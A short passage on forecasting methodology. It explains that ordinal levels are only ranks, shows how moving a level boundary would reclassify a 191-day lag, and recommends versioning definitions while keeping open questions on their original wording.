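Levels can't be linked by multiplication because they are only ranks. If an author moved the boundary between levels 2 and 3 from nine months to six, the May 2026 lag of 191 days would change from level 3 to level 2, even though the lag itself hadn't changed. The author should give each definition a version number and publish the old cases under both the old and new versions. Open forecast questions should keep the old version because people gave their probabilities for that wording.
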